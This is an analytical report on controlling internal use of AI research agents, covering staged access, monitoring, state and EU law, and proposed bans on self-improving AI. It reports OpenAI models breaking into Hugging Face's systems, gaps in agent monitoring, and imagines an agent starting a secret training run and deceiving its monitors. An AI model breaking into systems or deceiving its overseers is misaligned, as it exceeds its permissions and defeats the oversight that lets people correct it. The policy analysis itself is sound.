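Stix and colleagues would give full access to a few security-cleared employees, such as security researchers, and little or none to teams such as product and sales. Permissions would narrow as systems became more capable. The same rules would apply to AI systems that use other AI systems, since an agent may hand out more work than any employee.

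Limiting which tasks an agent may do at each stage would do more to control research than limiting the number of users, because a few researchers can direct thousands of agents. An agent could start on an isolated copy of the code, then propose changes to the production codebase, and only later get permission to start training runs. The company would learn about the agent at each stage before a mistake could affect the next model.

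#### Limits on what agents may change or launch

To reduce the risk of losing control, Stix and colleagues suggest limiting the percentage of critical code that a model can write autonomously. People would have to review and approve this code before the company used it. Other options include permissions that expire, separate networks, and a rule that two people must approve certain actions.

The word "autonomously" now matters most in that proposal. Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions, so a cap on all AI-written code would stop most of the company's engineering. A cap on code that no person has properly reviewed is more realistic, although it could still slow a company down a lot. If agents write 100,000 lines of critical code a day and reviewers can read 10,000 carefully, a rule that people must review half of it would limit the agents to 20,000 lines a day. The company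 could hire more reviewers, or use AI reviewers and accept the risk that they share the first model's blind spots.

Charnock and colleagues give examples of uses that a company might prohibit altogether, including putting code into production without approval, changing the model's own weights and accessing clusters of chips. The ban on cluster access would matter most for a High model, because an agent that can write a training program but cannot start it has to wait for a person, which lets the company ask what the run is for and how much compute it needs.

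#### Compute for safety work

If agents make research faster and chips become the bottleneck, safety researchers may have to compete for compute with projects meant to improve the product. A company could reserve a share of its compute for safety research. OpenAI took a less binding step in August 2026, when it moved safety and alignment work into its newly secured computing environments before other projects. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company was also putting more compute into understanding how its systems reason and act.

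A fixed share would be easier to check than a promise of priority, but the company would again have to define safety work and would have to choose the share without knowing how much is enough. If aligning each new model takes more experiments than the last, a constant 20% could be more than enough this year and too little the next.

#### Notice to government and disclosure

Stix and colleagues want companies to prepare a system card before using an AI system internally, much like the safety reports they publish with a release. Employees who use the system and selected government agencies would see the card. Companies and governments would also write emergency plans together for events that contradict the company's argument that the system is safe. The public would get only an outline, partly because detailed news of one company's progress could make others race harder.

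Charnock and colleagues would tell the public somewhat more. They list questions about a model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, and single out four as useful and fairly cheap to answer:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond
- how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones
- what safety measures apply to the internal models
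- what proportion of changes to the training code a human expert reviews, and how

The last answer would be especially informative about a High model, because it would show how much of the work on the next model nobody checks. Charnock and colleagues also ask how long agents typically run without human direction. They suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. If research sped up so much that a new model arrived every four weeks, three could come into use between scheduled reports, so timely reporting would depend mostly on the second trigger. They note one possible definition of that trigger from Delaney and colleagues, under which a company would update its report whenever something invalidated its previous safety argument.

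A company that revealed a large shift of compute to internal research might push its competitors to do the same, so Charnock and colleagues suggest giving such details only to regulators or trusted outsiders. Reports are also hard to verify, but Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. This argument is convincing only if someone is likely to discover the truth, so outside access to internal models is a valuable addition. Charnock and colleagues report that Acharya and Delaney also recommend regular reporting and some form of outside evaluation or oversight.

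### What OpenAI did in August and September 2026

OpenAI's response to Astra is the best evidence so far of what conditions on internal use look like in practice. It began with the July incident in which other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for jobs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided job by job which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

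On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

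OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and collect more evidence that the model was aligned. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, ten days after telling the public about the hold, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

Before OpenAI made Astra models widely available to staff as coding agents, the models had to pass what it calls "blocking alignment evaluations" and go through an initial period of restricted use. These steps resemble the tests and staged access that Stix and colleagues had proposed. In its account, OpenAI did not specify how long the restricted period lasts or what result would block a model. OpenAI also encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored every use of Astra that involved tools.

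The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the compute used to run the models it monitors, so if agents use 1,000 chips, monitoring them takes roughly 200 more. The percentage varies a lot between types of work and does not apply to the company's total compute. In October 2026, METR reported finding gaps in the monitoring OpenAI was using for its internal agents in July.

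OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and the extra safety work had delayed Astra's release by "a certain number of weeks". A delay of a few weeks matters to a company in a close race, but OpenAI was evidently able to bear it.

These steps were a response to Astra's hacking ability and the Hugging Face incident, not to self-improvement, where Astra was still below High. The stricter rules presumably cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which did reach High in self-improvement, because it is the successor to a model that is Critical in cybersecurity. They might not cover a model that was excellent at research but mediocre at hacking.

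### One model under different rules

Suppose a model has completed the task in OpenAI's 2023 pull-request example, and the company's researchers have merged the result. The model is not especially good at hacking. The company wants to give it to every researcher tomorrow and let it start training runs by itself.

| Rules | Release to customers | Use by all researchers tomorrow | Starting its own training runs |
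|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 rules | Not until safeguards bring it down to Medium | Allowed, unless security measures limit access | Allowed |
| Lower High threshold | Same, but the restriction would have begun earlier | Allowed, unless security measures limit access | Allowed |
| Critical threshold lowered to cover this case | No | Unclear without a rule on use | Unclear without a rule on use |
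| Required procedures | Depends on the release rules | No, tests and a small group come first | Only with a person's approval |
| OpenAI's 2025 rules | Allowed with sufficient safeguards | Allowed, with security controls if it is High | No specific limit |
| Autumn 2026 practice, if treated like Astra | Allowed with sufficient safeguards | No, alignment tests and a restricted period come first | No specific limit announced, but monitored |

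Under the 2023 rules, the model could begin its next project the same afternoon, as long as OpenAI had already tightened its security. With a lower High threshold, OpenAI would have tightened its security one or more models earlier, but the model could still begin the project that afternoon.

Under the 2025 rules, the self-improvement category would impose duties only if the company decided that the model was High. One successful pull request would not be enough to show this, because a High model must help every researcher as much as a strong engineering assistant would. If the company did decide that the model was High, the security controls would apply, and possibly the vaguer general rule about sufficient safeguards.

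The practice of autumn 2026 is stricter, provided that OpenAI applies it. OpenAI would at least have to monitor this model's reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, because that rule covers every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, regardless of hacking ability. But the monitors are designed to detect unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, not accelerating research. They could catch a model that disobeys, but they probably would not flag an agent that trains a better successor because a researcher asked it to.

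Required procedures are the only option in the table aimed at the cycle itself. The model would need a person's approval before each training run, and the company would have to treat the resulting model as a new system and test it before it did any research. Suppose tests take one week and restricted use lasts another two. If a new model arrives every 20 weeks, researchers have full use of the latest one for 17 of those weeks. If one arrives every four weeks, they have full use of it for only one week in four. Fixed waiting periods would slow a rapid cycle much more than ordinary progress, which is what Akash wanted procedures to do. The company would also have more incentive to shorten these periods as the cycle sped up.

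How much the procedures achieved would depend on how strict they were, a point Akash made about safeguards in general. A company could count as having a procedure if it trained a model until the model stopped failing a particular test, or if it refused to proceed until it understood much better how its models work.

### Rivals that do not wait

A careful company may fear that a less careful one will overtake it. In the discussion of Stein-Perlman's post, one participant expected that even a cautious leader would rush to build stronger models, and do too little to control the ones it had, if it thought an incautious rival was one to three months behind. Another participant expected the critical period to last closer to two years than two months, which would leave more room for caution. Three weeks of tests and restricted use would take up a large part of a one-month lead but very little of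 a two-year one.

OpenAI allowed for this problem in its 2025 framework. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that the company may change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. The conditions are that OpenAI first confirms that the risks have changed, acknowledges the adjustment publicly and keeps its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

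The clause fits internal use poorly because it depends on a rival's release. A competitor that used a High model only for its own research would be the more serious threat in a race to automate AI development, and OpenAI might not find out. OpenAI would then have to act on rumours, or weaken its rules without the public evidence that the clause seems to require. Disclosure would make rivals' practices easier to see, but Charnock and colleagues warn that companies could also use it to justify their own weak rules by pointing to a company with weaker ones.

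Other companies did not follow OpenAI's pause in August. Anthropic had once committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it weakened that commitment in February. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its guardrails already prevented the kinds of behaviour that might require such a pause. OpenAI resumed within weeks and released Astra on 3 September. The episode shows that a leading company can accept a short delay that its rivals do not share, but it is weak evidence that a company would accept a delay of many months, or would keep its best research model away from its own researchers while a competitor used its own freely.

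One company can therefore adopt tests, approvals and logs on its own more easily than a halt or a very low threshold. Akash did not expect voluntary commitments by individual companies to be enough, and was most hopeful about rules that governments could apply to all companies.

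## What laws require of models used only internally

Laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to AI models that a company never releases. Large developers must explain how they manage the risks of internal use, send the state regular summaries and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act may also apply, but this is legally unsettled. None of these laws limits how much of its AI research a company may hand over to its models.

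### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies once a developer starts training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a company has duties before it has a model to release. Most of these duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The full text is in *California SB 53* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

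California's legislators defined "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party. OpenAI's 2023 definition also involved outsiders. A large developer that deploys a model in California's sense must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model. It never has to publish one for a model that only its own staff use.

A large developer must still publish a safety framework and follow it. Three of the ten topics it has to address bear directly on internal use:

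- how the company reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to use a model "extensively internally"
- how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering, including by its own staff
- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

Every three months, the company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing. The law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, and the public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request.

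These duties cover only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Faster AI research is not on this list, so a company would have to consider it only if it could lead to one of the listed behaviors, for example if a research agent might train a successor that escapes. The definition also leaves out the risk that a company gains enormous power from a perfectly obedient agent.

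Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Most kinds of incident count only if they cause actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This exception covers much of what people fear from a misaligned research agent. But if an agent broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's models did in July, the break-in would count only if the agent injured someone, caused enormous damage or deceived its own developer in this way.

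SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to a manager. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to report and monthly updates on the investigation. These rules cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer without such duties who noticed an agent tampering with the training code would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

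An analysis for the California State Assembly lists late changes that made the bill less strict. Legislators removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosures, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, though the state can seek it for each violation.

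### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) share most of the wording of California's law, including the definition of catastrophic risk and the three framework topics on internal use. New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The main differences are in reporting and enforcement.

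| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Summaries on internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
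| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement. This is the closest any of the state laws comes to requiring permission for internal use, but the statement covers only details such as the company's owners, offices and contacts. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

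New York's regulator can also add reporting duties without a new law. For example, it could ask companies what proportion of changes to their training code a person reviews, which is one of the questions Charnock and colleagues want them to answer.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, sees unredacted documents, and checks whether the company has complied with the law's main section, which requires it, among other things, to follow its own framework. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. An auditor could therefore discover that a company had skipped a promised test of an internal agent, but would have much less to check if the company had never promised one.

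Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists 2027 as the start date for the Illinois Act's disclosure statements and whistleblower rules, and 2028 for its frameworks and audits. The Act gives no separate date for incident reports or summaries on internal use, so these duties presumably also begin in 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the attorney general can enforce the law.

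### The dispute over the EU AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with software, tools and an interface. The Act applies to a system when a provider places it on the market or puts it into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. A company could therefore argue that it has no duties under the Act for a model it uses only internally.

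Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, examines both sides and finds one argument for coverage especially persuasive:

1. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union".
2. A research agent is a system, because a model needs tools and permissions before it can edit code or start a training run.
3. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market.

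If all three steps hold, the Act covers both the agent and the model inside it. Kwon and Casper reach the same conclusion for most models that companies use internally. Pistillo also considers, with less confidence, a broader argument that any business use inside a company amounts to placing a model on the market. This would leave little difference between the Act's two phrases.

A company's best reply is that the same recital exempts a provider's own model if the provider uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for offering a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this exemption only in a footnote, but it could decide many cases. An agent that writes most of the code for the next commercial model looks essential to a product, but one that has just started suggesting experiments might not, and the company could say that its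 existing products would work equally well without it. Both sides rely on a recital, which can help a court interpret the Act but cannot override its articles.

The Act also has two exemptions for research. One covers models and systems built and used only for scientific research. A general-purpose model that a company also uses for other work would not qualify. An agent built only to improve commercial models probably would not qualify either, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research.

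The EU AI Act does not define "scientific" or "product-oriented" research, so Pistillo borrows a test from the EU's chemicals law, which looks at the scale and purpose of the work. By that test, training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study it would be scientific, while getting more work out of the company's chips would be product-oriented. Pistillo acknowledges that scale is an unreliable guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific, and that purpose can be hard to classify, since a basic discovery about learning may end up in the next product.

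The other exemption covers research, testing and development before a provider puts a system into service or places it on the market. It applies to building a research agent, but not to using the agent for the company's real work. Since a company can test an agent by giving it real work, it may be hard to tell when the exemption ends.

The Act could apply if a US company's European staff use the agent, or if they use research it has produced in the United States. Otherwise, the company has a much stronger case that it has no duties for the agent.

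### What the EU's Code of Practice would add

The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide meant to help companies comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models, as CSET explains. Its part on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), is for providers of models with systemic risk. They should consider the software around the model and the computing resources it can use, as well as the model itself. The same model could therefore need a new assessment when it becomes an agent with access to a company's chips.

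Of the rules here, the Code is the most explicit about research automation. It lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among the sources of systemic risk, so companies that have signed it must evaluate their covered models for this ability. The detailed report on each model must describe how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

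It is uncertain whether a company must provide such a report for a purely internal model. Kwon and Casper write that it need not, because the duty begins when a company places a model on the market, and that regulators would mainly see a high-level framework. But they also accept the argument from Recital 97 that most internally used models count as placed on the market. If that argument is right, companies should have to provide the detailed report for those models too.

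### Three weaknesses

Kwon and Casper published their analysis in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law. They identified unclear scope, assessments that cannot keep up with changing systems, and regulators' lack of information.

Kwon and Casper's main example of unclear scope in the US laws is the word "extensively", which neither California nor New York defines. A company could run an agent for months and describe the work as testing. Judging by the official texts, this seems to matter less than they imply, because the word appears in only one of the framework topics. The duties to manage the risks of internal use and to send summaries do not depend on it.

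The compute threshold could exempt more models as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a model takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train, and a research agent then finds a way to halve the compute needed. The company could train an equally capable model from scratch with 0.75 × 10^26 operations, which is below the threshold, so the state laws would not apply to it. California does require a yearly review of whether its definitions are still suitable.

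Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does, such as whether it does work the company relies on. This would suit research agents well, but regulators would depend on the company to describe the work accurately. A limit on the total compute an agent may use before its developer complies with the duties would be easier to verify, but it would be a less accurate measure of the danger.

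All the state laws handle systems that keep changing poorly. Suppose a company assesses an agent in January, then retrains it daily through February and gives it new tools. By March, the agent may be much more capable. The company must send the state a summary of "any assessment", but it may have nothing new to send if it hasn't reassessed the agent. The Code of Practice handles this better because it requires updates after material changes, such as access to more tools. But the company decides which changes are material, and thirty small changes may each look unimportant.

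Regulators' lack of information is the hardest problem to fix. The state laws require summaries without the underlying test results, and New York learns from registration which companies to watch but not which models they use. An agency can hardly ask about an internal model it does not know exists. Kwon and Casper contrast this with US nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, for which companies submit detailed plans in advance.

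The audits in Illinois should help, because outside auditors will see information that the regulator does not. The auditors are legally entitled to the materials they reasonably need to check compliance, which may not include access to the model. The ban on materially false statements and the protections for whistleblowers also give companies a reason to be accurate, but both work only if someone discovers an inaccuracy.

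### Six months with an unreleased research agent

Suppose a large developer in California runs an unreleased agent on its training code from January to June 2027. The agent's model is above the compute threshold, and staff in New York, Illinois and Paris also use it. The company has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

| Place | What the company must publish or report | When it must stop |
|---|---|---|
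| California | Publishes a framework that covers internal use, and sends two summaries of any risk assessments | If its own framework requires it |
| New York | The same, and files a disclosure statement before operating the model there | If its own framework requires it, or if it has not filed the statement |
| Illinois | Files a disclosure statement and sends two summaries, but needs no framework until 2028 | If it has not filed the statement |
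| EU, if the Act applies | Gives regulators a framework and probably a detailed report on the model | If the risk is unacceptable by its own criteria |
| EU, if the Act does not apply | Nothing about the agent | Never |

The public could learn from the framework that the company has rules for internal use, but not that this agent exists. State officials would receive the summaries, but the company would not have to include how much of the research the agent is doing.

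If the agent doubled the speed of research in March, that would not count as an incident under any of the state laws. The company would have to tell the states about the speedup only if it reassessed the catastrophic risk, and then only in its next summary.

If the agent started a secret training run in April and deceived its monitors to hide it, the company might have to report an incident, depending on whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The report would be due within 72 hours of the company having good reason to believe it did in New York and Illinois, and within 15 days in California. None of the three states would require the company to switch the agent off.

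If the company then released a successor in July that the agent had helped to train, the three states would require a public report on the successor, but the report would not have to mention the agent's role. The EU might learn more from the company's report on the successor, which would have to outline any plans to use other AI models to develop it further, even if the Act did not cover the agent itself.

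### Whether any law limits research automation

None of these laws sets a maximum level of research automation. The nearest thing to a limit is a company's own promise. California can penalise a large developer that breaks its published framework, and New York will be able to do so from January. A promise in that framework to halt development when a model becomes a superhuman researcher could therefore have legal force.

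OpenAI promises such a halt in its Preparedness Framework, but it wrote a separate document to comply with the laws in California and the EU, so it is unclear whether a state could enforce the halt. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

Companies that sign the EU's Code agree to continue developing or using a covered model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This applies to risks from research automation as well as from weapons and cyberattacks, and it can require a company to stop before release. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. If a company followed the Code's procedures and concluded that its safeguards were good enough for agents to do all of its research, the Code would not prevent this.

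## Proposals to ban internal use or self-improving AI

No current law limits how much of their research companies may hand over to AI, but since September 2026 several US lawmakers have proposed limits. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw any system that can automate AI research, even if only its developer's staff ever use it. In December a California state senator proposed a much narrower rule, which would make companies wait before using a new model for their own research.

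### Four prohibitions

| Prohibition | What has to stop | What can continue | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| On using one model internally | Staff using that model, at least for AI research | Testing it, and using older models | When the company shows it is safe, or after a fixed wait |
| On developing models past a threshold | Further development of any model above the line | Use of existing models, unless the rule covers that too | When adequate safeguards exist |
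| On AI that improves AI | AI systems doing AI research | Research by people, including training larger models | When regulators have rules in place, or never |
| On superintelligence | Building systems that match or outdo people at most things | Everything below that level | Usually never |

A company can obey one of these rules and still do what another forbids. If its agents were very good at AI research but mediocre at everything else, the company could have them do all of its research without breaking a ban on superintelligence. People could also build a superintelligence without any self-improving AI, by doing the research themselves and training ever larger models. If a rule covers only one model, researchers can keep using the previous one, which may be nearly as good.

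In its strictest form, Akash's call for a lower autonomy threshold would have come close to the ban on using one model. Suppose OpenAI had rated the task in its pull-request example Critical in 2023. It would have had to stop developing any model that could still do the task after safeguards. To resume, it would have needed safeguards that brought the model down to High by preventing it from doing such research on the production codebase, which would also have kept OpenAI's researchers from using it for that work. Until those safeguards were in place, a ban on internal use would have needed separate wording, because the 2023 rule stopped only development of the Critical model.

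### The bills in Congress

Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts a system as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if people could easily modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the ban on superintelligence as permanent. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules.

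The bill's clause on "precursor" traits matters more for a High model. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six of these traits, which it defines as ones that could lead to superintelligence. It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one of them, and deployment includes internal use. The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the traits also include deceiving people, helping to design weapons of mass destruction and modifying the system's own functions.

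A model that met OpenAI's 2023 definition would probably have the first trait, because OpenAI expected such a model to speed up its research at once. The bill would bar the company from even keeping the weights, which is much stricter than anything critics of the 2023 framework asked for at High.

In November Casar called for a narrower law. He posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, and told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on this alone might win some Republican support. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the broader bill. But Reason found that the term "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in that bill, without a definition, so the narrower proposal still doesn't define what it would ban.

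Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes a similar plan by Representative Ro Khanna, based on a summary Khanna gave to CNBC. The plan would ban recursive self-improvement. It would also bar models from changing their basic goals, or the controls that confine them and switch them off, unless people directed the change. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would also license the training and deployment of frontier models, and employees who disabled safeguards or logging could face criminal penalties.

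Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). It is not a ban, because a company could comply without ever using that ability.

### California's December bills

California legislators introduced several bills on 7 December 2026, the first day of their new session. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) attributes the moratorium to Senator Jerry McNerney. His bill is apparently SB 11, which Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) calls an outright moratorium.

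Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 is less sweeping but more detailed about how it would work. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains the bill's two main restrictions, which would begin on 1 April 2027. They would apply to developers that have spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations.

One proposed restriction would cap the share of a company's compute that may go to frontier research, including the compute that runs research agents. The company would have to use the rest for something else, such as serving customers. Because the cap is a percentage, a company that doubled its chips could still double the compute it uses for research.

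The other is the waiting period, a set time after a company last changed a model's weights. During this period, the company could train the model further, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve the company's architectures or training processes. This is almost the reverse of OpenAI's 2023 rules, which held a High model back from customers but let OpenAI's own researchers use it.

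The bill does not yet specify the length of the wait or the size of the cap. Suppose the wait is three months and effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example of an ordinary year. The company's newest model would have about 1.7 times the effective compute of the models doing its research. If progress were five times as fast, it would have about 16 times as much. The restriction would therefore slow a runaway cycle much more than ordinary progress. The wait also starts again whenever the weights change, so a company that retrained an agent every week could never use it for research.

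Lifland and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, support the bill but see several ways around it. A startup could use a large developer's new model for AI research on the day of its release, and the results might reach the developer. Models trained with less than 10^25 operations are exempt, and Lifland and colleagues think a new model below this limit could probably already beat the older, larger models that the developer would be allowed to use. That assumes very fast progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues use, it would take about two years to match a 10^26 model with a tenth of the compute. Slower progress would still weaken the rule over time.

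Another bill, AB 1, would set conditions on internal use instead of banning it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that developers would have to assess and address severe threats, including recursive self-improvement, before using a model internally or releasing it. In an emergency, state officials could also order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. They could therefore halt internal use of one model without a general ban on self-improving AI.

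The bills are still early in the legislative process, and Congress could override them. Newsweek describes a bipartisan draft that would block state laws on AI model development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it.

### International proposals

Lawmakers in the United Kingdom are also seeking a ban, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). The British government has proposed something milder. On 30 November, Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, according to a statement from the UK Prime Minister's Office. His proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents, but would not prohibit any kind of model or research.

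Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, drafted a much stricter international agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and stop research that brings superintelligence closer. Because the parties would not trust one another, they would track AI chips and check how each country used them. The researchers acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will for this. Lifland and colleagues hope SB 27 would buy time for a lasting slowdown of this general kind.

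### The argument for a ban

A company could adopt strict conditions on internal use without any ban. The case for going further has four premises:

1. The harm may be irreversible.
2. Warning may come too late for a law to be passed in response.
3. Conditions on internal use may fail without anyone noticing.
4. Companies cannot hold back alone.

If the harm were reversible, governments could correct mistakes as they appeared. If they had enough warning, they could wait for clearer evidence. A legal ban would be unnecessary if conditions worked reliably or if companies could agree among themselves to stop. A weakness in one premise therefore reduces the need for a ban, though it does not remove the case for other rules.

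### Irreversible harm and lost safety research

Khanna told CNBC that there was "actually a civilizational extinction risk". Sanders has compared the danger to the Chernobyl disaster and a global pandemic, which is weaker support for the premise that the harm would be irreversible, since people recovered from both kinds of catastrophe. If a company built a system that it could no longer switch off or correct, a government could not undo that, whereas it could lift a ban that turned out to be unnecessary.

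However, a ban can also delay safety research. A High model that can find ways to train better coding agents may also find ways to make them less deceptive. Read literally, a ban on AI that improves AI would stop both kinds of research, including experiments like those of Chen, Wen and Kirchner, whose agents devised training methods against bad behaviour. A ban on possessing such a model would leave safety researchers without the system they most need to study.

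SB 27 avoids much of this problem by exempting safety and security work from the waiting period. It would also let the state set a minimum share of compute for safety. Lifland and colleagues believe the bill might gain as much as a year, on quite optimistic assumptions, and that safety researchers could use that time well. Their progress would depend on whether they can learn what they need from existing models. If the most dangerous behaviour appears only in stronger models, a halt would delay much of the work on that behaviour as well as the danger itself.

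### Short warning and the problem of drawing a line

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* warns that automated research could compress years of progress into months or less. There are already signs of acceleration. Reason cites a November estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's role in research. This does not show that research as a whole has doubled in speed, because agents do worst on poorly specified tasks.

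SB 27 would take effect less than four months after its introduction. Lifland and colleagues call this very fast for a law but say it may still be too late. If each generation of models took four weeks, as in OpenAI's lagging indicator for its Critical threshold, a company could train about four generations in that time. Mowshowitz would have been too worried about poor implementation to support the bill a year ago, but he supports it now because he thinks self-improving AI may be less than a year away.

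Accepting this premise means banning systems before they have done serious harm. Reason objects to this and argues that Sanders and Casar's bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. When announcing the bill, the sponsors themselves said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is almost the wording of the first precursor trait. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

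Casar replied to critics in September that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. That is a fair answer to the claim that the bill would ban AI in general, but not to Reason's charge about frontier models. OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement and reports that its agents are meaningfully speeding up research. On a plain reading of the first trait, OpenAI could not lawfully possess Astra. Supporters of a ban could accept this and argue that companies have already gone too far, but they would then have to defend withdrawing products people already use as well as preventing future ones.

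Three uses of AI show how hard it is to write a narrower rule. The entries below are interpretations of the proposals' main provisions, and a court or regulator might interpret those provisions differently.

| Use | Sanders and Casar's first trait | Khanna's ban | SB 27's waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool that completes lines of code | Only if it greatly accelerates AI research | Probably allowed | Possibly covered, if its suggestions materially improve training |
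| An agent that tunes training runs | Probably banned | Unclear | Covered |
| An agent that chooses and runs its own research | Banned | Banned if it builds better versions of itself | Covered |

Thousands of good code-completion suggestions could save a company more time than one mediocre research agent. A rule based on acceleration might therefore allow the agent but ban code completion, which looks like ordinary assistance because a person decides what to write and accepts or rejects each suggestion.

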